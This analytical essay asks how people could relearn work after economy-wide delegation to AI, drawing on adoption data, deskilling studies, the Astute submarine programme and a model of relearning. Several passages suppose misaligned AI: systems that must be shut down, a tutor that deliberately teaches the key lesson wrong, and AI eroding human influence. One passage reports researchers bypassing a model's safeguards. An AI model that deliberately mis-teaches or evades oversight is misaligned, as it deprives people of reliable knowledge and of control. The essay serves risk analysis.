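Suppose that in most sectors and most countries, AI systems plan production, design machines, write software, diagnose patients and keep the accounts. People who used to do this work stop practising it, and young people never learn it. Then people have to take the work back, perhaps because the systems prove to be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims nobody intended, or because they break down, or because a government or company withdraws them.

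How much help people could still get from AI would depend on what had gone wrong. A government that had withdrawn a model could switch it back on to keep hospitals running. A fault in one company's model might leave other companies' models working. But if the systems were misaligned, people could not safely ask them for instructions and might first have to shut them down.

The length of the delegation matters as well. Suppose a working life lasts 40 years, a trade has equal numbers of workers of every age, and nobody learns the trade after AI takes it over. Then

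share of workers who have never done the work = years of delegation ÷ 40

After one year, 2.5 percent of workers have never done the work, and nearly everyone else is only slightly out of practice. After 20 years, half have never done it, and the rest, even the youngest, have not done it for two decades. The worst version of the scenario therefore requires delegation that is both very widespread and very long-lasting.

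### How far AI use had spread by 2026

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of working-age people worldwide who used AI at 17.8 percent for January to March 2026, up from 16.3 percent in the previous quarter. At that pace, the share would reach about 22 percent by the end of the year.

The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1 percent. Switzerland's was 37.8 percent (Microsoft, 2026), and the United States ranked 21st with 31.3 percent. The share was above 30 percent in 26 economies. It averaged 27.5 percent in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South.

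These are estimates, which Microsoft makes by scaling up anonymised data on the use of its own platforms to each country's population (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). They are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They count anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an accountant who no longer does any bookkeeping.

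Figures on AI at work come closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, cited a finding that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. In January, Anthropic (2026) found that people still used Claude mainly for a limited set of tasks, mostly related to coding. After allowing for how often Claude succeeded and how important each task was, Anthropic estimated that it could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. In a survey the company launched in April (Anthropic, 2026), over 35 percent of respondents predicted that AI would be able to do most of their work within a year.

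People have not stopped doing everything that AI can do. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, cites a 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers. More than half said they could fully hand off no more than a fifth of their work, and they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check. The share is probably higher now because the models have improved, but these were some of the heaviest users in the world, and they were still practising most of their trade.

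For now, almost every country has plenty of people who can do its work without AI. The scenario would require AI use to spread much further and, more importantly, to shift from helping workers with a task to fully replacing them.

### Europe in 1947 and the scenario compared

The right-hand column of this table describes the scenario after a couple of decades of delegation. Its entries are assumptions or inferences, since no such economy exists to observe.

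| Asset | Europe in 1947 | After economy-wide delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | Mostly intact, with severe losses in some industries | Intact, but people may be unable to run some of them |
| Written records | Usable by people who knew the trade | Plentiful, but partly written by AI for AI |
| Credit | Scarce dollars, then American grants and loans | Money may be available, but foreign suppliers have lost the same skills |
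| Practised skill | Mostly intact | Long out of practice, or never learnt |
| Working organisations | Firms, ministries and unions with experienced staff | Firms and ministries with legal powers but few experienced staff |
| Intact outside economy | The United States, with Sweden and Switzerland on a smaller scale | None |

A modern economy stores far more information than Europe did in 1947, so records look like the strongest asset in the right-hand column. But records work best for people who already know most of what they need, as with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' factory reports. A manual can tell a mechanic to replace a bearing when it starts to sound worn, but the mechanic has to know what a worn bearing sounds like.

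Credit would lose much of its value too. The French firm could get a $10,000 machine tool under the Marshall Plan because an American company knew how to make one. If no company could make the tool without AI, no loan would be large enough to buy it. Credit could still pay people's wages while they trained, if there was food to buy.

Stocks of goods, an asset missing from the table, might be in better shape than in 1947. An economy that lost its AI suddenly might have full warehouses. These would give people some time to learn, though food and fuel would probably last only months.

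The loss of organisational knowledge is easy to overlook because a company keeps its name, property and contracts even when its staff forget how to run it. But a steelworks depends on people knowing whom to call when the ore is late and which customer can wait a week. German firms protected this knowledge by keeping their skilled staff through the collapse of 1945. A company whose AI systems had handled such matters for 20 years would have to work them out again while its suppliers did the same.

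### Machines built for AI operators

A German fitter in 1948 could use a lathe from 1940 because its makers had designed it for a person to operate. Designers who expect an AI to operate their equipment have no such reason to include dials, labels, walkways or a speed slow enough for a person to follow.

An AI system might run a warehouse by putting each delivery on whichever shelf is free, so that shoes lie next to engine parts and boxes of the same product are scattered around the building. This saves space and works well as long as the system can find everything. If the system stops working, people can carry on slowly with a readable list of locations, but without one they can hardly use the goods.

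The same could happen with factories, power grids and software. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to work at a scale "too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They also describe AI-drafted laws that citizens can't understand without AI's help. People who inherited such a legal system could have intact courts and statute books and still not know what the law required.

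A count of its machines would therefore overstate what the economy could produce. If it kept all its machines but people could run only 40 percent of them, its usable capital would be 40 percent of the old level, a far lower share than either part of Germany had left in 1948. Extra machines would not help either, because a new boring machine can put a truck factory's idle capacity to use only if the workers on the rest of the line know their jobs.

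How likely this is depends on choices engineers are only beginning to make. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) carries a notice about the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. The company is opening a preview to research labs and advanced manufacturers. Such a standard could make it easier to do without human operators, but it could equally require every device to have manual controls. Most of today's equipment was built for people to use, and factories often keep machines for decades, so this obstacle would grow slowly.

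### Evidence on skill loss from AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021 to detect adenomas. It covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

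Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the unaided examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Once the centres had AI, they chose at random which examinations would use it, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult cases.

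However, the comparison between the earlier and later months was not randomized. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports several published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, there were only 19 doctors, and the study did not report how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though both probably should have if the doctors had become less skilled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

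The review also notes that an earlier randomised trial found that AI of this type didn't help doctors detect more growths, so it is odd that they should have come to depend on it. Both results make sense if doctors pay less attention when they have the AI, and its help only makes up for that. In that case, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of concentration rather than their knowledge of what an adenoma looks like. Three months seems too short for experienced doctors to forget that, and they could probably recover a habit much faster than lost knowledge.

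Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports a series of trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was removed they did significantly worse than people who had worked without it, and they were more likely to give up. The effect on persistence is worrying for the delegation scenario, since people would have to relearn difficult work after years of getting immediate answers. But the trials measured behaviour shortly after people had used AI, and the effect might fade within days.

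An experiment with logic puzzles had a more mixed result. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. As a group, they did substantially better in the last round than in the first. But in the last round, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 of those who had not. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, so the gap does not show that AI held them back.

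The puzzle study also found that people's scores with AI were a poor guide to what they could do alone. A forecast based on the middle round overestimated AI users' scores in the last round by an average of 0.22 items per minute. If the same holds at work, a forecast based on a country's output before it lost its AI would overestimate what its workers could produce afterwards.

Other trials concern people learning new work. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI and skill loss, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI weren't significantly faster, and they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. In a much larger trial, nearly 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group attempted data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did better while they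 had it, but the trial doesn't show that they could have done the tasks without it.

When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the overall output of its experienced software developers did not change compared with that of developers elsewhere in Europe, according to a study that Hua cites. But the ban came only months after the chatbot's release, so few developers could have become dependent on it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people working with AI can often do more than before, but that field evidence for skill loss is thin and research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way. That is a fair summary. The experiments make it likely that some people do worse when they lose AI they have just been using, but none followed people through years without practice, which the scenario assumes.

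### *Gradual Disempowerment* on reversing delegation

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with whether people would have the power to take the work back than with whether they could do it again. They argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and that companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, strikes, elections and protests lose force. People might then see what was happening and be unable to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

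On this argument, delegation would be hard to reverse. A company that brought people back would have higher costs than competitors that did not, and a country that did so could fall behind its rivals. Firms and individuals would invest less in training for any job they expected AI to take over, so skills would begin to decline before AI was ready to do the work. In the most extreme version, AI systems would control so much of the economy's spending that markets would stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive.

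The paper offers an argument rather than measurements. Its closest real example is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such governments can become less answerable to their people, but they still depend on human workers, so the example supports only the first step of the argument.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The delegation scenario drops that assumption, because people take the work back after something has gone wrong with the AI. If the systems have failed, companies no longer have a cheaper alternative to human workers, and governments again need people to work, pay taxes and keep order. People would regain much of their bargaining power at once, but not their skills. If misaligned systems were still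 running, people might have neither the bargaining power nor the skills.

Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The subsidy would also keep some people practised in the work, which would be useful even if the rest of their argument proved wrong. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get round it. Many countries would also need to adopt the limits, or the strongest economies could be those where people had the least influence.

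### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

AI access was suddenly withdrawn on a small scale in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

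The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

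Most developers seem to have switched to another model with little trouble. Hua followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 for pull requests (proposed code changes) on the public site GitHub. While Fable 5 was available, they named it in 82.3 percent of the pull requests in the sample. During the suspension, they named it in only 0.9 percent and named Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.6 percent. Opus 4.8 is an older Anthropic model that had scored about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test.

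Their work hardly changed. They opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. Hua also compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. When Fable 5 came back, the former users named it in only 26.9 percent of their pull requests, although new usage limits may partly explain that.

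This measure is rough. In a sample of these pull requests, developers had merged 95 percent themselves, so a merge shows only that the developer was satisfied with the code. Nearly all pull requests were already being merged, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. The number of pull requests had no such ceiling, though, and it did not fall.

Anthropic's cybersecurity partners had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, which the company describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Some US organisations regained access with government approval on 26 June. Even after the controls ended, the model remained limited to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan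 (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That reduced the alternatives, though older models from both companies stayed available.

The developers replaced one AI model with another and did not have to do the work themselves. Their position was more like that of a French importer switching American suppliers than that of Europe without the United States. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to lose a skill. The episode shows that users can cope with losing the best model when a good one remains, but not how they would cope with losing all of them.

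It does show how quickly a government can cut off users in other countries. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for new AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. An industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Those customers could guard against another American order by keeping another country's model ready, but their staff would get no more practice at working without AI.

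## How could people relearn the work with no outside economy to teach them?

If no other economy could send teachers, people taking their work back from AI would have to learn it from the few among them who could still do it. How long that took would depend heavily on how many of those people were left.

### A model of relearning

A simple model can illustrate this. Let s be the share of posts that a competent person can fill. It grows as people learn:

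ds/dt = (p + q s)(1 − s)

The left side is the yearly rise in that share. On the right, 1 − s is the share of posts that still lack a competent person. Outside teachers fill those posts at a constant rate p. People inside the economy who are already competent fill them at a rate q s, which rises as their numbers grow. The same equation can describe how a new product spreads through advertising and word of mouth.

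The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose q is 0.5 a year. While learners are plentiful, each competent person then trains one more every two years. Integrating the equation gives the time it takes to get from a starting share s₀ to a later share s₁, where ln is the natural logarithm:

t = 1/(p + q) × ln [ (p + q s₁)(1 − s₀) / ((p + q s₀)(1 − s₁)) ]

With 1 percent of posts filled at the start and no outside teachers, reaching 50 percent takes

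t = 2 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 2 × ln 99 ≈ 9.2 years

With outside teachers at p = 0.1, it takes

t = 1/0.6 × ln [ (0.35 × 0.99) / (0.105 × 0.5) ] ≈ 1.67 × ln 6.6 ≈ 3.1 years

With no outside teachers but 20 percent of posts filled at the start, it takes

t = 2 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 × ln 4 ≈ 2.8 years

| Posts filled at the start | Years to reach 50%, no outside teachers | Years to reach 50%, with outside teachers |
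|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 3.2 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 |

People who still have the skills can matter as much as outside teachers because they can also train others. When a fifth of posts are filled, q s is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so they teach as fast as the outsiders would. An economy that starts at 1 percent spends 6.4 of its 9.2 years reaching that point. Outside teachers save it six years, compared with only about one year for an economy that starts at 20 percent.

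Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use almost the same equation for recovery after people stop delegating to AI, but they track the average level of skill instead of a share of posts. A small constant in their equation represents what people can relearn when almost no skill remains. Recovery takes 28 time units if the constant is 0.25, which they associate with an individual's leftover ability, and 77.8 if it is 0.01, their figure for an institution that has lost its skill.

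Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. That depends on how fast people learn. With the constant at 0.01, skill in their equation rises from zero to the halfway point in about 9 years if q is 0.5, but in about 350 years if q is 0.013, the value they fitted to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, taken as a yearly rate. The slower rate is a poor guide to relearning, because none of those countries had stopped teaching mathematics. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not yet their predictions about thresholds and recovery.

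Most of what the simple model leaves out makes recovery look too quick. It treats trades as independent, but a hospital can't reopen properly until someone can run the power station. It uses one learning rate for every trade. If q were 0.25, as it might be for a trade with a long apprenticeship, the 9.2 years would become 18.4. It also assumes that newly trained people can teach at once, that teaching takes no time away from production, and that nobody forgets anything or goes hungry. However, the model also ignores people who are merely out of practice and might relearn quickly, which could make recovery look too slow.

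### Skill that is hard to write down

The model also assumes that people learn from other people. A low starting share would matter much less if they could learn just as well from books, but much skill is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes the usual way of passing it on, in which novices work beside experts and give their labour in return for training.

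A study of physicists shows how much a written account can leave out. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one. One other group built what it believed was an exact copy, could not get it to work and gave up.

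Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

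Builders also wasted effort on things that did not matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted answering visitors truthfully without telling them everything. People rebuilding an economy together would have less reason to hold back. But even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand which details mattered, so they could not have written a complete manual.

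Without personal contact, learning can take decades. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists did not repeat Russian measurements on sapphire until twenty years later. He attributes the delay partly to a lack of tacit knowledge.

People have recovered a lost technique without outside teachers, though. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the American W76 nuclear warhead. When the US nuclear weapons agency set out to refurbish the warheads, it no longer knew how to make the material. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes government auditors, who found that the agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all of its experts had retired or left. Specialists searched the old records and eventually worked out how to make Fogbank again, but the upgrade was delayed.

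The effort to recover Fogbank is encouraging because so little had survived. But Fogbank was a single material, and the experts trying to recover it worked within a functioning economy, where they could buy instruments and chemicals from firms that still knew how to make them.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain did have outside teachers when it lost much of its ability to design and build nuclear submarines. In 2011 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of what went wrong with the Astute class. The government signed the contract in 1997, almost 20 years after Britain had designed the previous class. By then, employment at the shipyard in Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Many suppliers had left the business, so parts the designers had planned to reuse were no longer available.

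The yard had designed and built surface ships in the meantime. This kept some people in work, but nuclear submarines were so different that it did little to preserve the skills they required. Old drawings could not replace those skills either, because they contained little detail. The craftsmen had relied on years of experience to decide how to build what was drawn.

By the middle of 2002, the programme was at least three years late. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence arranged for the American submarine builder Electric Boat to help. About 100 of its designers and managers took part, a dozen or so in Barrow and the rest by a secure data link from the United States. They set up the design software, helped produce the detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers to stand hull sections upright for fitting out. One of them eventually became the project's director. Like the consultants in the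 Indian textile experiment, they stayed while the local staff did the work.

The first submarine entered service in August 2010. By then, official estimates put delivery 57 months behind schedule and the contract £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over its original price. Lost skill was only one of the causes. The price had been unrealistic from the start, the design software was much harder to use than expected, and the ministry had given a company responsibilities it was not ready for.

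The Astute case is good evidence that outside teachers help, since the design began to make progress after they arrived. It also suggests that the model's three years may be too short. Britain still had thousands of shipyard workers, money and an ally that had never stopped building submarines, but the first boat took seven more years. Some of that time would have been needed to build and test any submarine.

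### Substitutes for the United States

The United States supplied postwar Europe with goods, credit and know-how. Manuals, recordings and retired practitioners could replace only the know-how. AI systems that people still trusted, or places where people had kept doing the work, might supply some goods, credit and know-how.

| Substitute | Goods | Credit | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and recordings | None | None | Useful to people who already know related work |
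| Retired practitioners | None | None | Good, but their numbers fall every year |
| Places or trades that kept human practice | Some | Some, if they have a surplus | Good in the trades they kept |
| AI systems that people still trust | Possibly plentiful | Some, through the goods they produce | Possibly excellent |

Goods would be the most urgent need, because people have to eat while they learn. Stockpiles could replace American shipments until they ran out, but credit would help only if somebody had goods to spare.

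Retired practitioners could teach from experience, but not indefinitely. If people start work at 20 and nobody learns a trade after AI takes it over, its youngest former practitioners will be 60 after four decades. They would also be out of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes skill lost through disuse as the simplest kind of loss to treat in principle, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. *AI Debris* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of organisations, which often expect their abilities to return once they remove an AI system and then find that they lack skilled staff. The two accounts are compatible, because a surgeon may regain lost skill with practice, but a hospital that has dismissed its surgeons has nobody to retrain.

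Firms could record what their experts know before they leave. *Expert Mind* (2026) presents an experimental system for the energy industry that captures experts' knowledge and lets other staff ask it questions. But the system relies on a language model, and if that model became unavailable, staff would need the original recordings in a form they could search themselves.

Places where people still did the work themselves would be the closest substitute for the United States. A region with its own working farms and machine shops could send food and tools as well as teachers. Only a very large region could feed many others, but even a small one could teach. Teaching would take time from the teachers' own work. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that requests for talks had stopped his development programme for a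 year.

### Uneven delegation

Delegation to AI has been very uneven so far and may stay that way. Some countries might ban AI from certain jobs, some customers might pay extra for human work, and some trades might prove hard to automate. Some people would then still know how to do the work and could teach others, so the worst version of the scenario would not happen.

This is a strong objection to the scenario, but it holds only if the surviving skills are the ones people need. Poorer countries currently use AI least, and many of them never had the industries that a rich economy would have to rebuild. A country with many experienced farmers and builders could help greatly with food and housing but still be unable to teach anyone to make a turbine.

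It also matters who holds the remaining skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members work with or without AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Their skill grows when they work alone and fades when they use AI. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. Others have a reason to copy the people who work without AI if those people hold most of the skill, but if AI users hold it, it fades because they aren't practising it.

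This suggests that a few people doing a job full time are worth more than the same amount of skill spread thinly among people who no longer do it. But in the model, holdouts would find it hard to win others back while AI still worked. In one example, a population that relied on AI returned to independent work only if AI-assisted work was worth less than about a third of an expert's work. Doubling the speed of relearning raised that threshold to about half, while the speed of skill loss did not affect it.

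The model is theoretical and assumes people choose freely between AI and their own skill, whereas people in the delegation scenario may have no choice. Still, if AI keeps improving, competition alone is unlikely to sustain pockets of human practice, so somebody would have to want them and pay for them.

### Better records

Records are also far better now than in 1947. A British productivity team could bring home a report with some factory layouts, while a modern firm could film its best technicians for thousands of hours. Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge* proposes, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that learners could acquire expertise faster by studying large libraries of examples in context.

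AI can also find things in those records that experts have trouble explaining. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which children had made mistakes in mathematics, with replies from both novice tutors and expert teachers. The model turned the experts' approach into a list of steps. People who had never taught mathematics then wrote their own replies to other children's mistakes. Some first read the list, some read guidance based on interviews with experts, and some received no guidance.

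With no guidance, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. The experts' guidance reduced the gap to 0.43 points, and with the AI's list there was no measurable gap.

This result weakens the claim that tacit knowledge can pass only from person to person. It is especially relevant here because the product was a page of instructions, which people could still read after switching the AI off. But the instructions improved on the experts' guidance mainly by making the replies more caring, with no significant difference in how useful the replies were. An AI model also did the scoring, although experienced tutors checked the criteria on a sample. And replying to a child is easier to explain in writing than welding or surgery, because the reply itself consists of words.

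The method also needs recordings of experts at work, and nobody makes new ones once AI has taken over a job. Better records therefore answer the objection only if people make them while plenty of practitioners remain and update them as equipment changes.

### AI as the teacher

The Marshall Plan could send a manager to America for six weeks, whereas an AI tutor could be available to every learner all day, in any language, which might make outside teachers unnecessary. In the relearning model, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the wait from 3.1 years to 1.1, even when only 1 percent of posts are filled at the start.

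AI tutors can already match human ones in some subjects. *StudentBench* (2026), a randomised study run that summer, found that students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to postgraduate courses, gained as much from AI tutoring as from human tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reported an earlier trial in British schools that compared human tutors with Google's LearnLM model. Pupils made similar immediate progress with either, and reviewers found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted.

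Some of the evidence is less positive. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) notes that early evaluations found modest benefits at best. In its own experiment, an AI tutor helped beginners correct 64 percent of their errors. But there was no evidence that adding a personalised explanation to a general one improved their learning, and explaining the right answer did not reliably work better than just showing it. The beginners still thought the explanations were more effective.

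These studies cover school and exam subjects, where good textbooks already exist, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could teach someone to run a steelworks. I expect it would help a lot with the theory and less with tasks that require touch, smell or timing, at least until it could watch the learner work.

An AI teacher would be most useful if people had lost only some of their AI systems and could learn from one that still worked. They would then have much less need for an outside economy to teach them, though they would still need food and parts.

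Learning from an AI is riskier if it is the same system that people no longer trust. A misaligned AI could teach almost everything correctly but deliberately teach the most important thing wrong. A low rate of accidental errors, like LearnLM's, doesn't protect against deliberate ones. Expert tutors also supervised the AI's sessions in the British trial, and an economy that had lost its experts would have few people to do that.

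Learners would be poor judges of an AI teacher. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found that computer science students usually excused or played down their tutors' mistakes, whether they thought the tutor was a person or an AI. One student's AI tutor accepted a wrong answer, and the student noticed only after seeing the model answers. Park and colleagues cite a finding that 42 percent of non-expert doctors accepted incorrect diagnoses from AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three rounds and found signs that relying on AI weakens their ability to check its answers, though much of the evidence is their own confidence.

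People could still learn from an AI they don't trust when the work itself provides a quick and safe test. For example, a learner can bend a practice weld until it breaks, and the result doesn't depend on what the AI said. But a wrong drug dose or a missing safety margin in a bridge might not show up for years. For such lessons, people would need practitioners to check the material, or textbooks written before the trouble began. Comparing several AI systems would help only if they didn't share the same fault.

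A small group of practitioners could therefore make an AI teacher much more useful. If AI drafted the lessons and practitioners only checked them, each practitioner might train twice as many people. In the model, doubling q to 1 means that going from 5 percent to 50 percent takes 2.9 years instead of 5.9.

### Preparations and their cost

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three things that would make it easier to switch off an AI system: independent fallback systems, people who have kept their expertise, and tested procedures for the change. Keeping these experts is probably the most expensive, because they need salaries and real work for as long as the AI is running.

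The US Navy faced a similar choice when it expected several years without a new submarine to design. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* that keeping a core of designers and engineers would cost less than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later. Costs would be lowest with a core of about 800 at Electric Boat and 1,050 at the other submarine yard, including those who would have had work anyway. One Navy research centre would need another $30 million to $35 million a year to keep its specialists.

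That saving depended on knowing that the Navy would need the designers again in about 2014. A country preparing for the loss of AI would be insuring against something that might never happen, so it could not count on getting its money back.

The designers also needed work, such as improving an existing submarine or designing new ones that might never be built, but Schank and colleagues doubted that this would preserve their skills as well as a real project would. Barrow's experience with surface ships supports that doubt. Similarly, human practitioners would need to treat real patients and repair real machines. Some of them would have to be beginners, or the skills would be lost when the current staff retired.

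A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that work done by people costs three times as much as the same work done by AI. Keeping a share f of it in human hands then raises the total cost of that work by 2f:

| Share kept in human hands | Extra cost of the work | Years to reach 50%, no outside teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9.2 |
| 5% | 10% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.8 |

The first few percent of work kept in human hands save the most time for their cost. Going from 1 percent to 5 percent saves 3.3 years, and it takes another 15 points to save about as much again. Few countries would pay 40 percent more for everything to keep a fifth of all work in human hands, but they might do so for trades that the others depend on, such as electricity, water, farming, medicine and machine repair. If those trades made up a tenth of the economy's costs, keeping a fifth of their work in human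 hands would raise total costs by 4 percent.

Alternatively, everyone could practice regularly. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised their long-run skill from 0.159 to 0.305, on a scale where 1 is full skill, so they still lost most of their ability. They had to do 40 percent of tasks without AI to keep just over half. Park and colleagues estimate that people would produce about 20 percent less on days without AI, or 4 percent less over a week if they worked without it one day in five. If AI tripled what a person could produce, the weekly loss would be closer to 13 percent.

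Aviation already has a mild version of this. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low. Pilots have an obvious reason to stay in practice, since they may have to take over within seconds, but an accountant might find it harder to see the point.

Other preparations would cost much less. Firms could film their experts now, while they still have them, and use AI to turn the recordings into manuals. They could then give a manual to a beginner, switch the AI off and see whether the beginner could do the job. The physicists Collins studied discovered that their instructions were incomplete only when they tried to build the laser.

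Countries could also share the cost by each keeping different trades in practice. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, advised Britain to keep a core of submarine designers between programmes and to work more closely with other countries. If ten countries each maintained a tenth of the trades, each could teach the other nine. But each would have to trust the others to send engineers when needed, and few governments would want to depend on a neighbour for the people who could restart their power stations.
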